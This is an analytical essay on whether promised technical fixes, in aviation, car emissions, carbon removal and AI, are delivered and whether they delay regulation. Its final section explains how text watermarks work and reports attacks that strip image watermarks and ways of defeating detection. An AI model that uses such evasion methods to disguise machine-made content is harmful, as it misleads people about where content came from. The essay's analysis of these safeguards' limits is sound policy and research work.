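A better test uses promises that had a numerical target and a deadline before anyone knew the outcome. The aviation industry has made dozens of them. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol left emissions from international flights out of countries' limits and gave responsibility for them to the UN's aviation agency, ICAO. Since then, airlines have faced proposals for ticket taxes and limits on airport growth, and have often responded with targets for more efficient aircraft and cleaner fuel. In 2017, for example, Virgin Atlantic cited its efficiency target when it supported a cut in Scotland's tax on flights.

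Beevor and Alexander (2022), in *Missed Targets*, searched two decades of reports and archived web pages for such targets that began and ended between 2000 and 2021. They covered industry bodies, three large British airlines and Britain's air traffic service. They did the work for Possible, a British climate charity that wants a levy on frequent flyers. According to Possible's summary of *Missed Targets*, the industry had missed, abandoned or "simply forgotten about" all but one of more than 50 targets.

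That count is less reliable than it sounds. Beevor and Alexander wrote that they "do not seek to verify whether targets were met", and looked only at what companies set and later reported. They gave no numbered list, so nobody can check the total, and they included fuel goals set by governments as well as by the industry. Companies also don't always miss the targets they abandon. Possible's review counts one success, an easyJet efficiency target, but it also describes an earlier easyJet target, a 3% cut in fuel per passenger-kilometre by 2011, that the airline appears to have met easily and then stopped mentioning.

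The 50 targets are not all separate trials. IATA, the airlines' trade association, lowered a single fuel target several times, and a British industry group adopted targets that a European one had already set. A Wilson interval for one success in 50 would run from 0.4% to 10%, far narrower than any from the ten cases, but it would overstate the precision.

The individual histories are more useful than the total:

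| Who set it, and when | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NATS, Britain's air traffic service, 2008 | 10% less CO₂ per flight by 2020 | 7% |
| Virgin Atlantic, 2007 | 30% less CO₂ per tonne-kilometre by 2020 | 18% by 2019 |
| ICAO's experts, 2010 | About 25% less fuel burn in new single-aisle aircraft by 2017, on the way to 29% by 2020 | 15% |
| IATA, 2009 | 1.5% better fuel efficiency a year to 2020 | 2.3% a year by 2019, on IATA's figures |
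| IATA, 2007 | 10% alternative fuel by 2017 | Under 0.002% in 2018 |
| IATA, 2011 | 6% alternative fuel by 2020 | Far below 0.1% |
| IATA, 2018 | About 2% alternative fuel by 2025 | 0.6% |

The targets counted as "missed" fell short by very different amounts. The early fuel targets failed almost completely, while NATS, Virgin Atlantic and the aircraft makers achieved 60% to 70% of what they or the experts had aimed for. Even a partial shortfall could mean a long delay. Transport & Environment's *New plane fuel efficiency gains are more than a decade late* reported a projection that new aircraft would reach ICAO's 2020 efficiency goals about 12 years late.

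IATA's efficiency target is the strongest evidence against Possible's headline. IATA (2019) announced that airlines had improved by 2.3% a year since 2009, well ahead of the target, and used the same statement to argue against passenger taxes. Beevor and Alexander point out that 2009 was a convenient starting year, because efficiency jumped by 6.8% in the following twelve months. That one year supplied about two-fifths of the improvement needed by 2020. Without it, the improvement was still roughly 1.7% or 1.8% a year, so airlines as a group seem to have been on course until the pandemic emptied their aircraft. The target was also weaker than one IATA had announced two years earlier, which was a 25% improvement between 2005 and 2020, or 1.9% a year.

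IATA's reply on fuel is less convincing. It told Possible that the 10% goal was "never a formal target" and came from a speculative chart. But IATA stated in its 2009 annual report that it had set a target in 2007 of 10% alternative fuel by 2017, and its chief executive repeated the target in a speech that May.

The fuel targets for 2025 had not yet come due when the review came out. IATA's *Sustainable Aviation Fuels (SAF) Fact Sheet* (2026) estimates output in 2025 at 2.4 billion litres, about a third of the seven billion IATA had expected. This shortfall was much smaller than the earlier ones, and output had grown about 60-fold in five years. IATA expects slower growth in 2026, to about 0.8% of jet fuel. It says the blending requirements that the European Union and Britain introduced in 2025 have failed to speed up production. Output nearly doubled that year, but it had also doubled the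 year before without the requirements, so one year's figures cannot show whether they helped. *IATA To Review 2050 Net-Zero Timeline* (Ryan, 2026) reported in June that IATA would reconsider its date for reaching net-zero emissions, with fuel supply one of the main obstacles.

*Are technology myths stalling aviation climate policy?* (Peeters, Higham and colleagues, 2016) tracked technologies instead of targets. It followed nine proposed ways to cut aviation's emissions through 1,294 newspaper articles from 1994 to 2013. These were chosen from a brainstormed list of 20, mainly by how often each appeared on the internet. The paper classed four as abandoned: hydrogen, animal fats, fuel from the jatropha shrub, and aircraft shaped like a single large wing. Two others, lightweight composite materials and wings shaped for smoother airflow, had reached ordinary airliners but saved little fuel. Newspapers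 had reported a 20% fuel saving for composite aircraft, whereas the engineering estimate for making half the structure from composites was 1% to 4%.

Peeters and colleagues measured press attention and chose the nine technologies themselves, so their count of four abandoned is not a failure rate. A technology can still succeed after the press stops covering it. For example, their animal-fat category included a KLM flight on used cooking oil, and IATA reports that most sustainable aviation fuel now comes from wastes and residues. Waste-based fuel has outlasted its press coverage, although the total amount of sustainable fuel is tiny.

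### Reference-class forecasting

The standard method for finding and using a base rate is called reference-class forecasting. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the theory behind it in the 1970s, and Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, turned it into a method for planners. They called it taking the "outside view". The inside view, by contrast, builds a forecast from the plan's own steps and schedule, and tends to be too optimistic because it leaves out problems nobody has thought of. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) and *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) describe three steps:

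1. Find a group of similar past projects, called the reference class.
2. Work out how their results were distributed, for example how many ran 10%, 50% or 100% over budget.
3. Compare the new project with that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

Choosing the reference class is the hard part, which *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes as "both art and science". The paper also warns that the outside view may miss extreme outcomes that have no precedent. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, gives the usual minimum as 20 to 30 past projects. Ten promised fixes are far fewer than that, and bombs, cigarettes and browser settings have less in common than roads do.

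Flyvbjerg and his colleagues have a far larger collection, with more than 22,000 projects. Alexander Budzier, who works with him at Oxford, gave the latest figures in Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026). Half of the projects came in on budget or better, 8% were on budget and on time, and 0.5% also delivered the benefits their planners had promised. Flyvbjerg's co-author Dan Gardner gave almost the same figures in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023).

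The 0.5% figure is the share of projects that passed all three tests together, so it does not mean that only one project in 200 was worth building. The published numbers don't give the share that finished on time. It must be at least 8%, and would be 58% if every project that went over budget had finished on schedule. Budzier also warns against relying on these measures, citing the Sydney Opera House, which was late and far over budget but is now one of the world's best-known buildings. He runs a firm that advises on large projects, so he has an interest in showing that planners need help.

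The data still show that success rates fall quickly when projects must pass several tests at once, even for familiar things such as roads and computer systems, so the pattern in the table isn't peculiar to companies trying to avoid a ban. Budzier also found that the strongest warning of a cost overrun was people on the project saying that it was unique. Backers of a promised fix often say that theirs is unique when somebody mentions an earlier one that failed.

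### A defensible starting point

A forecaster could defend these ranges for a policy promise about a fix that nobody has yet proven in use. They are judgements, because no formula can combine ten hand-picked cases with a set of overlapping airline targets.

| Outcome | Starting range |
|---|---|
| Somebody builds a working version | 50% to 90% |
| It arrives on time | 10% to 50% |
| It works as well as promised | 5% to 40% |

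The range for "built" is close to the interval for eight cases in ten. For "on time", four in ten is probably too high, because two of those four cases are doubtful and airlines missed every fuel deadline they set. The low end for "as good as promised" reflects the strict count of none in eight, and the high end allows for failures being about three times as easy to find as successes.

The chance of delivery needs a different starting estimate for a single large plant than for a policy promise. Most planned carbon capture projects at coal plants never reached construction, so even a 50% chance would have been far too high for any one of them.

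## Why do promised fixes fall short, and why are they accepted?

A forecaster who knows why earlier fixes fell short can adjust those starting ranges for a new one. Five mechanisms recur, and a promise by Europe's carmakers involved several of them. In 1998 their association, ACEA, promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars sold in Europe to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The carmakers wanted to avoid EU legislation, according to IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005). By 2003 the average had fallen almost 12% from its 1995 level. By 2006 they were clearly going to miss the target, according to *How Clean are Europe's Cars* (2009), by the campaign group Transport & Environment. The EU introduced binding targets in 2009.

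### Tests are easier than use

The M85 bomblet failed about ten times as often in Lebanon as on a Norwegian test range. Cars also perform worse in use than in tests. *From Laboratory to Road* (2019), by the clean-transport research group ICCT, compared official and real emissions for about 1.3 million vehicles. In 2001 new European cars emitted about 8% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test. By 2017 they emitted 39% more.

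Suppose a car's official emissions figure falls from 170 grams per kilometre to 120 over those years, while its emissions on the road fall from about 184 grams to 167. The official figure falls by 50 grams, but emissions on the road fall by only about 17.

A laboratory test has to be repeatable, so it leaves out much of what drivers do, such as accelerating hard or running the air conditioning. Engineers also know what the test will measure and can design for it. Transport & Environment (2018) attributed carmakers' success in meeting their 2015 targets largely to loopholes in the test. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the ICCT's figures are consistent with its conclusion.

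These targets were binding, so a restriction does not solve the problem. An earlier edition, ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2015), credits the binding targets with cutting official emissions and notes that carmakers reached the 2015 level two years early, despite doubts that they could. It also finds that emissions in everyday driving had fallen much less. The law gave companies a reason to act, but part of the improvement was only in test results.

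### New measures and later dates

When a fix cannot meet its target, its backers can change what they count, as Israel Military Industries did by leaving out unarmed duds. They can also set a new target. Finland's national airline, Finnair, had an emissions target for 2020, but when that year came, its financial statements no longer mentioned the target, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). By then, the airline had promised to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

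*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) covers 1,041 companies that had emissions targets for 2020. Of these, 633 (61%) met their targets, 88 (9%) missed them, and 320 (31%) never disclosed the result.

A missing result does not always mean a failure. Some companies had replaced their targets with more ambitious ones, and as a group the 320 cut their emissions about as much as the companies that reported success. But among the companies whose results Jiang and colleagues could work out from published emissions, 63% would have missed their targets. If that share held for all 320, the true failure rate would be about 28% instead of 9%.

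Deadlines slip easily when missing one has no consequences. The Pentagon could cancel its 2018 deadline for cluster munitions because it had set the deadline itself. Among the 88 companies that missed their targets, Jiang and colleagues found no significant effect on share prices, environmental ratings, shareholder proposals or the tone of press coverage. The press reported only three of the failures. Yet announcing a target had improved both ratings and coverage.

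Publicity may change this. Two of the three reported failures, at FedEx and Kraft Heinz, made headlines, and the companies' shares fell about 4% and 6% relative to what the market would predict. Two cases are weak evidence, and because both companies had admitted the failure in their own reports, investors may have punished them for being honest. Targets also disappeared more often in countries that required environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may lose less by quietly dropping a target than by missing it. A penalty for missing a target therefore does little unless companies must also report the result.

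### Why a firm may stop once the threat has passed

DuPont stopped its research on CFC substitutes when the threat of regulation faded. A small model shows why a firm might do this even if its original promise was sincere. Let C be the cost of finishing the fix, L the firm's loss if a restriction arrives and it has no fix, and p the chance that the restriction arrives. If the fix would prevent the whole loss, it is worth paying for only when

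C < p × L

Suppose the fix costs $30 million and the restriction would cost the firm $200 million. The firm should finish the fix if the chance of a restriction is above 15%.

| Situation | Chance of restriction without a fix | Expected loss | Worth paying $30 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bill is before the legislature | 40% | $80 million | Yes |
| Legislators shelve the bill because of the promise | 10% | $20 million | No |
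| The law bans the product until the fix works | 100% | $200 million | Yes |

The engineering is the same in the first two rows. The promise lowered the chance of a restriction, which weakened the firm's reason to keep the promise. It saved the firm $60 million in expected losses, whether or not anyone finishes the fix. A firm could therefore profit by spending several million dollars on a pilot plant and advertising, and then stopping.

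Real fixes may also fail, so the firm has to multiply the expected loss by the chance that the fix works. If that chance is 25%, the three figures fall to $5 million for the shelved bill, $20 million for the live one and $50 million for the ban, and only the ban now justifies the work. Firms therefore need a more certain threat of restriction to attempt a difficult fix than an easy one.

The model leaves out any money the firm could earn from the fix, as carmakers could by selling emergency brakes. In the model, the threat also disappears for good once legislators shelve the bill. If they set a date to review the bill and the firm believes them, p stays high.

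Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator and a polluter who can reach a voluntary agreement instead of waiting for a law. In their model, the polluter generally cuts pollution more when a law is more likely, and a strong enough threat can, but may not, lead to the level of cuts that is best for society. When there are several polluters, each is tempted to leave the cuts to the others, which makes an agreement less likely. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* adds that in some circumstances a government does better to threaten regulation than to make it certain.

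These are theoretical results, and the evidence from practice is thinner. One research summary, *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation*, reports that voluntary commitments did little to reduce emissions but that the threat of regulation reduced them significantly. The European car pledge fits this pattern. Carmakers began introducing ranges of fuel-saving models during 2008, when binding targets were on the way. But oil prices were also at a record high, and several countries had started taxing cars by their emissions, so the coming targets were only one of the reasons.

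### Users who trust the fix

A fix can also make people less careful, as when worried smokers switched to light cigarettes instead of quitting. The best-known study of this effect is *The Lulling Effect* (1984), by the economist Kip Viscusi, on the child-resistant caps that the US government began requiring on aspirin and some other drugs in 1972. Viscusi pointed out that the caps would reduce poisonings only if children did not get more access to the bottles. Parents who found the caps awkward might leave them off, or stop putting the bottles out of reach.

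Viscusi's *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* found no downward shift in poisoning rates for products with safety caps. Poisonings from related products without caps increased, which Viscusi attributed to parents becoming less careful with medicines in general.

CPSC's *National Poison Prevention Week Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* (1993), from the government agency responsible for the rule, reaches a very different conclusion, crediting the caps with saving perhaps 700 children in about twenty years. Both conclusions depend on an estimate of how many children would have been poisoned without the caps, which nobody could observe. The agency also counted deaths, while Viscusi looked at poisonings, most of which are not fatal. The caps may well have saved lives while making some parents careless, in which case the benefit was smaller than engineers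 would have predicted from testing the cap alone.

### How climate promises and targets changed together

These mechanisms help explain why fixes disappoint, but not why governments keep accepting new ones. In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, McLaren and Markusson (2020) looked for an answer in thirty years of climate policy, which they divide into five phases, each with its own way of stating the goal and its own favoured technologies.

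| Phase | How governments and experts framed the goal | Technologies they counted on |
|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere | Energy efficiency, forests, nuclear power |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Cut emissions by a percentage by a set date | Efficiency, switching fuels, carbon capture |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Keep carbon dioxide below a set concentration | Carbon capture, also on plants burning wood or crops |
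| Durban and Doha, 2011–12 | Stay within a total budget of emissions | Removing carbon dioxide from the air, mainly with those same plants |
| Paris, 2015 | Keep warming below a set temperature | More kinds of carbon removal, perhaps later solar geoengineering |

McLaren and Markusson argue that each promise made slow action look acceptable, because a better option seemed to be coming. When the technology failed to arrive at scale, emissions had risen further, and meeting the next target depended even more on that technology. It had begun as a way to save money but became essential to the plan. They say scientists and modellers often make such promises in good faith.

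Computer models played a large part in this. Economists use them to find the cheapest way of meeting a climate target. The models discount future costs, so a dollar spent later counts for less than a dollar spent now. Suppose removing a tonne of carbon dioxide will cost $200 in fifty years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, this counts as about $17 today. The cheapest plan in the model is therefore to remove the tonne later rather than spend $50 to avoid emitting it now, even though nobody has yet built the machine that would remove it.

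Mitigation deterrence is the risk that the prospect of carbon removal will weaken or delay cuts in emissions. Analysts can easily show it in a model by taking carbon removal out and seeing how much faster emissions have to fall, but it is much harder to show in politics. McLaren and Markusson establish that promises and targets changed over the same decades, and that planners came to depend on technologies that hardly existed. Because they have no country without such promises for comparison, they cannot establish that governments would otherwise have cut emissions faster. They acknowledge that the patterns are "not tightly correlated" and take their national examples mainly from Britain. They also describe influence in both directions, with politicians asking for technologies that would spare them unpopular decisions.

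*Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions* (Carton, Hougaard and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the dispute over that question and found that researchers' conclusions depended on their method. Some researchers test whether individuals change their minds, while others study how industries and governments use the idea of carbon removal. Carton and colleagues preferred the second, broader approach but said it needed more evidence from actual cases.

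*Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay*, by Markusson, Buck and colleagues, introduces a set of such cases, all from Europe. In Denmark, for example, officials and companies gave a large role in climate policy to biochar, a charcoal that stores carbon in soil. This made it easier to leave the country's intensive livestock farming unchanged, although nobody knew whether farmers could use biochar on the scale required. Delay could result without anyone there intending it. The case studies mostly identify a risk of delay and don't measure how much has occurred.

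Supporters of carbon removal usually reply that the world needs both removal and rapid emissions cuts. Markusson, von Rothkirch and Dooley argue in *Beyond 'doing both'* that saying this does little to prevent the prospect of removal from discouraging cuts unless supporters explain how they will achieve both.

### Does the offer of a fix lower support for a restriction?

Researchers can test part of this claim directly by telling one group of people about a fix and not telling another. The clearest evidence of an effect comes from six experiments that compared a carbon tax with a "nudge", which would enroll households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. In the first experiment, 70% of people supported the tax when it was the only option, but only 55% did when the nudge was also available, even though they could choose both. They rated the two policies as about equally effective,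 although the tax would cut emissions far more.

Support for the carbon tax fell from 72% to 63% in one repeat, which could have been chance, and from 45% to 26% in another. Offering a nudge on retirement savings made no difference to support for the tax, so people were not simply reluctant to choose two policies at once. People with policy experience were affected too. Among graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy, 76% supported the tax when researchers asked about it first, but only 59% did when they asked about the nudge first.

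The effect was also easy to remove. When researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax rose from 60% to 72%, and the nudge remained just as popular. The choices were hypothetical, and a nudge is an existing policy tool rather than an unproven technology. Still, the result suggests that people had overestimated the nudge and would accept a more demanding policy once they understood its limits.

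Studies have given mixed results on whether learning about carbon removal weakens support for climate policy. In 2017, Wolske and three colleagues showed 984 American adults information about carbon removal. Reading about machines that take carbon dioxide from the air, for instance, made climate change seem less threatening, which lowered support for cutting emissions. In some cases, other reactions to the same information partly offset this. Reading about planting forests had no such effect. Later work by members of the same team found that discussing carbon removal did not limit support for climate policy, according to the Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy*.

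Learning about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, may even increase support for cutting emissions. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts*, asked 1,571 Americans to vote on an imaginary carbon tax. Support was 68.7% among those who had read about the technology and 65.5% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After statistical adjustments, the difference was 3.5 percentage points and just passed the usual test of significance, but the adjustments included people's opinions of the tax, which reading about the technology could have changed.

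Larger experiments have mostly found little or no effect. In a 2024 experiment with 2,509 Americans, giving some of them balanced information about solar geoengineering did not significantly change their average support for cutting emissions. It did make them less confident that technology could solve the problem without such cuts. A Facebook trial with about 340,000 people also found little effect in either direction, except from extreme messages.

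The wording may explain some of the disagreement. As Cherry and colleagues note, earlier work by Kaitlin Raimi and others found that presenting solar geoengineering as a major solution lowered support for cutting emissions. People promoting a fix usually describe it that way, so experiments with balanced information may underestimate the effect of a real campaign. A risky plan to spray particles into the upper atmosphere may also alarm people, whereas a filter on a cigarette or a chimney reassures them.

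A more basic objection to relying on these studies is that public opinion may not decide whether governments delay cutting emissions, as Olaf Corry, a scholar of international politics, argued in an exchange reproduced by MacCracken (2025). Ministers, officials and negotiators made most of the deferrals in the record, often after talking to the industry concerned. Of the people tested in these experiments, the policy school graduates were the most similar to these decision-makers.

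### Would the restriction have come anyway?

Some fixes fail even though their backers weren't trying to avoid a restriction. The backers may have been too optimistic. The biologists at Asilomar expected to have weakened bacteria soon but waited up to two years for them, even though the rules gave them a strong reason to hurry. A late fix is therefore poor evidence that its backers were insincere.

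Engineering can also be too hard for any threat of a ban to help, as with the clean bomb and Kemper's gasifier.

Lack of money is harder to separate from the incentive model. McLaren and Markusson attribute the failure of carbon capture partly to high costs, public opposition and the collapse of investment after the 2008 financial crisis. A financial crisis is an outside shock, but if a company or government department cuts the budget for a fix because the restriction no longer looks likely, underfunding is how the fourth mechanism works in practice.

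The most serious challenge is that politicians might never have imposed the restriction. In the worked example, if the chance of a restriction had been only 5% from the start, the expected loss would have been $10 million, and the firm would not have built the fix. Its promise would have delayed almost nothing and only given politicians a more attractive reason for a decision they had already made. President Bush's 2001 decision on power stations looks much like this, since he mainly objected to higher electricity prices.

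One rough way to judge whether a promise delayed a restriction is to look at what happened after the promise failed. When the government cancelled the first FutureGen in 2008, Congress still did not limit carbon dioxide from coal, which suggests that the missing technology had not been the main obstacle. After the European carmakers' pledge failed, binding targets followed within about three years, so that pledge is more likely to have delayed a restriction, by up to eleven years. The actual delay could have been much shorter, because concern about the climate had grown since 1998 and nobody knows when European governments would otherwise have agreed on a law.

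## Which restrictions on AI have waited for a technical fix?

The clearest case, as with car emissions, comes from the European Union, which in July 2026 postponed its main requirements for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards for meeting them were not ready. Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons have also argued that better targeting technology will protect civilians, though they now rely more on other arguments. The sponsors of the American campaign to block state AI laws did not promise a technical fix, so that campaign is not a third case.

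AI companies have made other technical promises when no particular restriction was at stake. These are evidence of how often the companies deliver, but not of whether a promise can delay a law. Three of the six promises in the table are too recent to score, including both promises with a restriction pending.

| Promise | Date due | Position in late 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Restriction delayed or opposed** | | | |
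| Standards for high-risk AI in the EU | April 2025, then August 2025 | One published; duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Late, but too recent to score |
| Weapons that spare civilians through better targeting | None | Talks on possible rules continue until 2028 | Too recent to score |
| **No specific restriction at stake** | | | |
| Robust watermarks on AI images and sound | None | In wide use, but removable; the EU now requires marking | Partly kept |
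| OpenAI's opt-out tool for creators | 2025 | No release by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| OpenAI's solution to superintelligence alignment | July 2027 | Team dissolved in 2024; problem unsolved | Too recent to score |
| Anthropic's filters against weapons misuse | Before releasing a model that needs them | In use since May 2025 | Kept |

### Europe waits for its standards

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines two groups of high-risk systems. The first is standalone systems in sensitive areas, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The second is AI that helps keep a regulated product, such as a medical device, safe. Providers will have to manage risks such as bias and inaccuracy, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the first group and a year later for the second.

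The Act states the duties in general terms, so a company has to work out what counts as, for instance, an appropriate level of accuracy. Standards are meant to settle this by specifying tests and procedures. A company that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply. It can also comply without a standard, but then it has to show for itself that it meets the duties.

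The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these documents in May 2023. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that has since been updated. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the two starting dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun. Late standards and guidance were only part of the reason given in its preamble, which also says that countries had been slow to set up the authorities responsible for the rules and that keeping the original date could have raised costs significantly.

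A standard is also a weaker fix than a catalytic converter, because it can specify how a company should test hiring software for bias but doesn't remove the bias. The EU also didn't offer standards as a replacement for the law. The closest precedent is the American exhaust limits of the 1970s, which were also delayed. But American regulators set interim limits, whereas the EU set no interim version of its high-risk duties.

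The law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes how the Commission had first proposed to tie the starting dates to the standards. The duties for standalone systems would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than December 2027. The duties for products would have begun twelve months after the confirmation, and no later than August 2028. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the guidance was available, the duties for standalone systems would have begun that September.

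Under the final law, the duties start on the latest dates the proposal allowed, even if the standards are ready early, but companies no longer have an incentive to delay the standards. The proposal could have given them extra months if the standards were late, and they employ many of the experts who write them. With a fixed date, a late standard only makes compliance harder. The date has already moved once, though, and a fixed date works only as long as companies believe it won't move again.

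The delay will still matter after 2027. A provider that puts a system on the EU market before the duties begin can generally keep selling it without meeting them until the design changes significantly. A hiring system launched in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt from the duties for years, though most software changes too often for this to last.

Some critics thought the delay did too little for companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and only gave the EU more time.

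The same regulation also created a restriction that does not wait for a standard. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as general image generators if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with them and the provider lacks adequate safeguards, such as filters or refusal training.

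Like the cluster munitions treaty, this exempts products that have the fix. The treaty lists design features, whereas the EU's preamble says safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the abuse. Regulators can therefore look at how well a safeguard works in use, including against people who try to get around it. The preamble sets no maximum failure rate, so regulators will have to decide what counts as sufficient.

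### Better targeting as an argument against a weapons ban

Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members also failed to agree on cluster munitions. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) that it makes no sense to ban weapons based on the current state of technology, because the technology might improve.

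Two years later, the US government developed this argument in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the talks that lists five ways autonomy could reduce harm to civilians. The first is making weapons that destroy or deactivate themselves, and the paper notes that the cluster munitions treaty recognises the value of both features. It does not mention that the treaty exempts only a few weapons from its ban, and that these must have several other features as well. The other four are noticing civilians sooner, predicting an attack's effects better, aiming more accurately, and giving soldiers under fire more time before they shoot back. The paper concludes that governments should encourage such innovation instead of trying to "stigmatize or ban" it.

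More accurate weapons can spare civilians because an army can fire fewer of them and use smaller warheads. In the paper's best-known example, a few laser-guided bombs destroyed a bridge in Vietnam that had survived hundreds of sorties over seven years. But people chose the target, so the example is no evidence that software can tell a soldier from a civilian, which is the main question about autonomous weapons. The paper also gives no error rate or date, so nobody can tell whether the promise is late or broken.

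The Israeli system Lavender recommended people in Gaza as targets and left the decision to an officer. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) repeats reports that officers often spent about twenty seconds on each recommendation and that about 10% were wrong. The figures come from unnamed intelligence officers who spoke to journalists, and the Israeli army has denied using AI to identify terrorists. According to the same accounts, rules allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for one low-ranking target. If the accounts are right, the number of civilians killed depended on those rules as well as on the software's accuracy.

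The United States still opposes a treaty, but technology is no longer its main argument. In 2023 the State Department said it was "not the right time" to negotiate binding rules, and Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Washington feared a treaty would hamper life-saving uses. By 2026, according to the Lieber Institute, American delegates kept making three other arguments: the laws of war already require human judgment, a fixed standard of human control could put forces at a disadvantage, and commanders remain accountable whatever the machine does. A government that holds these views would probably oppose a ban even if nobody expected targeting to improve.

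Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert talks, warned in March 2026 that "we will be overtaken by technological developments" if governments waited (Al-Monitor, 2026). The convention's review conference that November was supposed to decide what came next. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations on rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement and about a dozen against (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026). The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) put the number in favour at around 100 and named the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents.

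The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. On 21 November the governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without saying whether it would be binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, though the secretary-general had wanted a binding deal. The talks have produced no restriction after more than a decade, but a promised technical fix does not explain most of the delay.

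### American attempts to block state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but only Congress or the courts can override a state law. By late 2026 Congress had not passed a general bar on enforcing state AI laws.

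The sponsors mainly argued that companies could not follow fifty different sets of rules and that the burden would help China. Some added that existing laws against fraud and discrimination already covered AI. They did not promise that engineers would soon make AI safe, or offer to remove the bar if engineers failed, so the episode is not evidence of whether promised fixes arrive.

A separate bill from Senator Ted Cruz came closer to such an exchange. It would have let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules if they explained how they would manage the risks, so a regulator would at least have had a specific plan to check.

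### Watermarks

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to develop watermarks or other "robust" ways of showing people that AI had made a sound recording or an image, but they set no date for doing so.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that software can detect. The commitment did not cover text, but text is the easiest way to see how a watermark works. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues at the University of Maryland described one method in early 2023:

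1. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among many possible ones.
2. Before each choice, the software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
3. It makes the green tokens slightly more likely.
4. A detector with the same key reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens.

Ordinary text should contain green tokens only as often as chance predicts. If T is the number of tokens, G the number of green ones, and γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list, the detector calculates

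z = (G − γT) ÷ √[Tγ(1 − γ)]

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a 200-token passage contains 130 green tokens instead of the expected 100. The z-score is about 4.2, which unmarked text would reach about once in 90,000 passages. If somebody rewrites half the passage, the count may fall to around 115 and the z-score to 2.1, which unmarked text would reach about once in 60 passages. A teacher checking hundreds of essays could not safely accuse anyone on that basis.

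Google built a related system, SynthID, and tested it on nearly 20 million answers from its Gemini chatbot. Users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. Google says detection becomes much less reliable when someone translates the text or thoroughly rewrites it.

Image watermarking uses one neural network to make tiny changes to the pixels and a second to detect them. These watermarks often survive cropping and compression, but other attacks can remove them. In a 2024 competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, the winning team removed about 95% of the watermarks with little visible damage. In 2025, researchers at the University of Waterloo presented UnMarker, an attack that does not need access to the detector. After the attack, the most resistant of the seven schemes they tested detected at most 43% of watermarked images.

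These watermarks are useful when nobody is trying to remove them, for instance when someone shares a picture without knowing where it came from. They are much less useful against a determined forger, who can try to remove the mark or use a generator that doesn't add one. The companies had promised "robust" methods, so they have only partly kept their promise.

Google said in late 2025 that it had marked more than 20 billion images, videos and other items. OpenAI and others attach Content Credentials, a signed record of an image's origin, to the file, but a screenshot of the image doesn't include the record. Many social networks also failed to pass the information on. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and they had to open the description to see the note.

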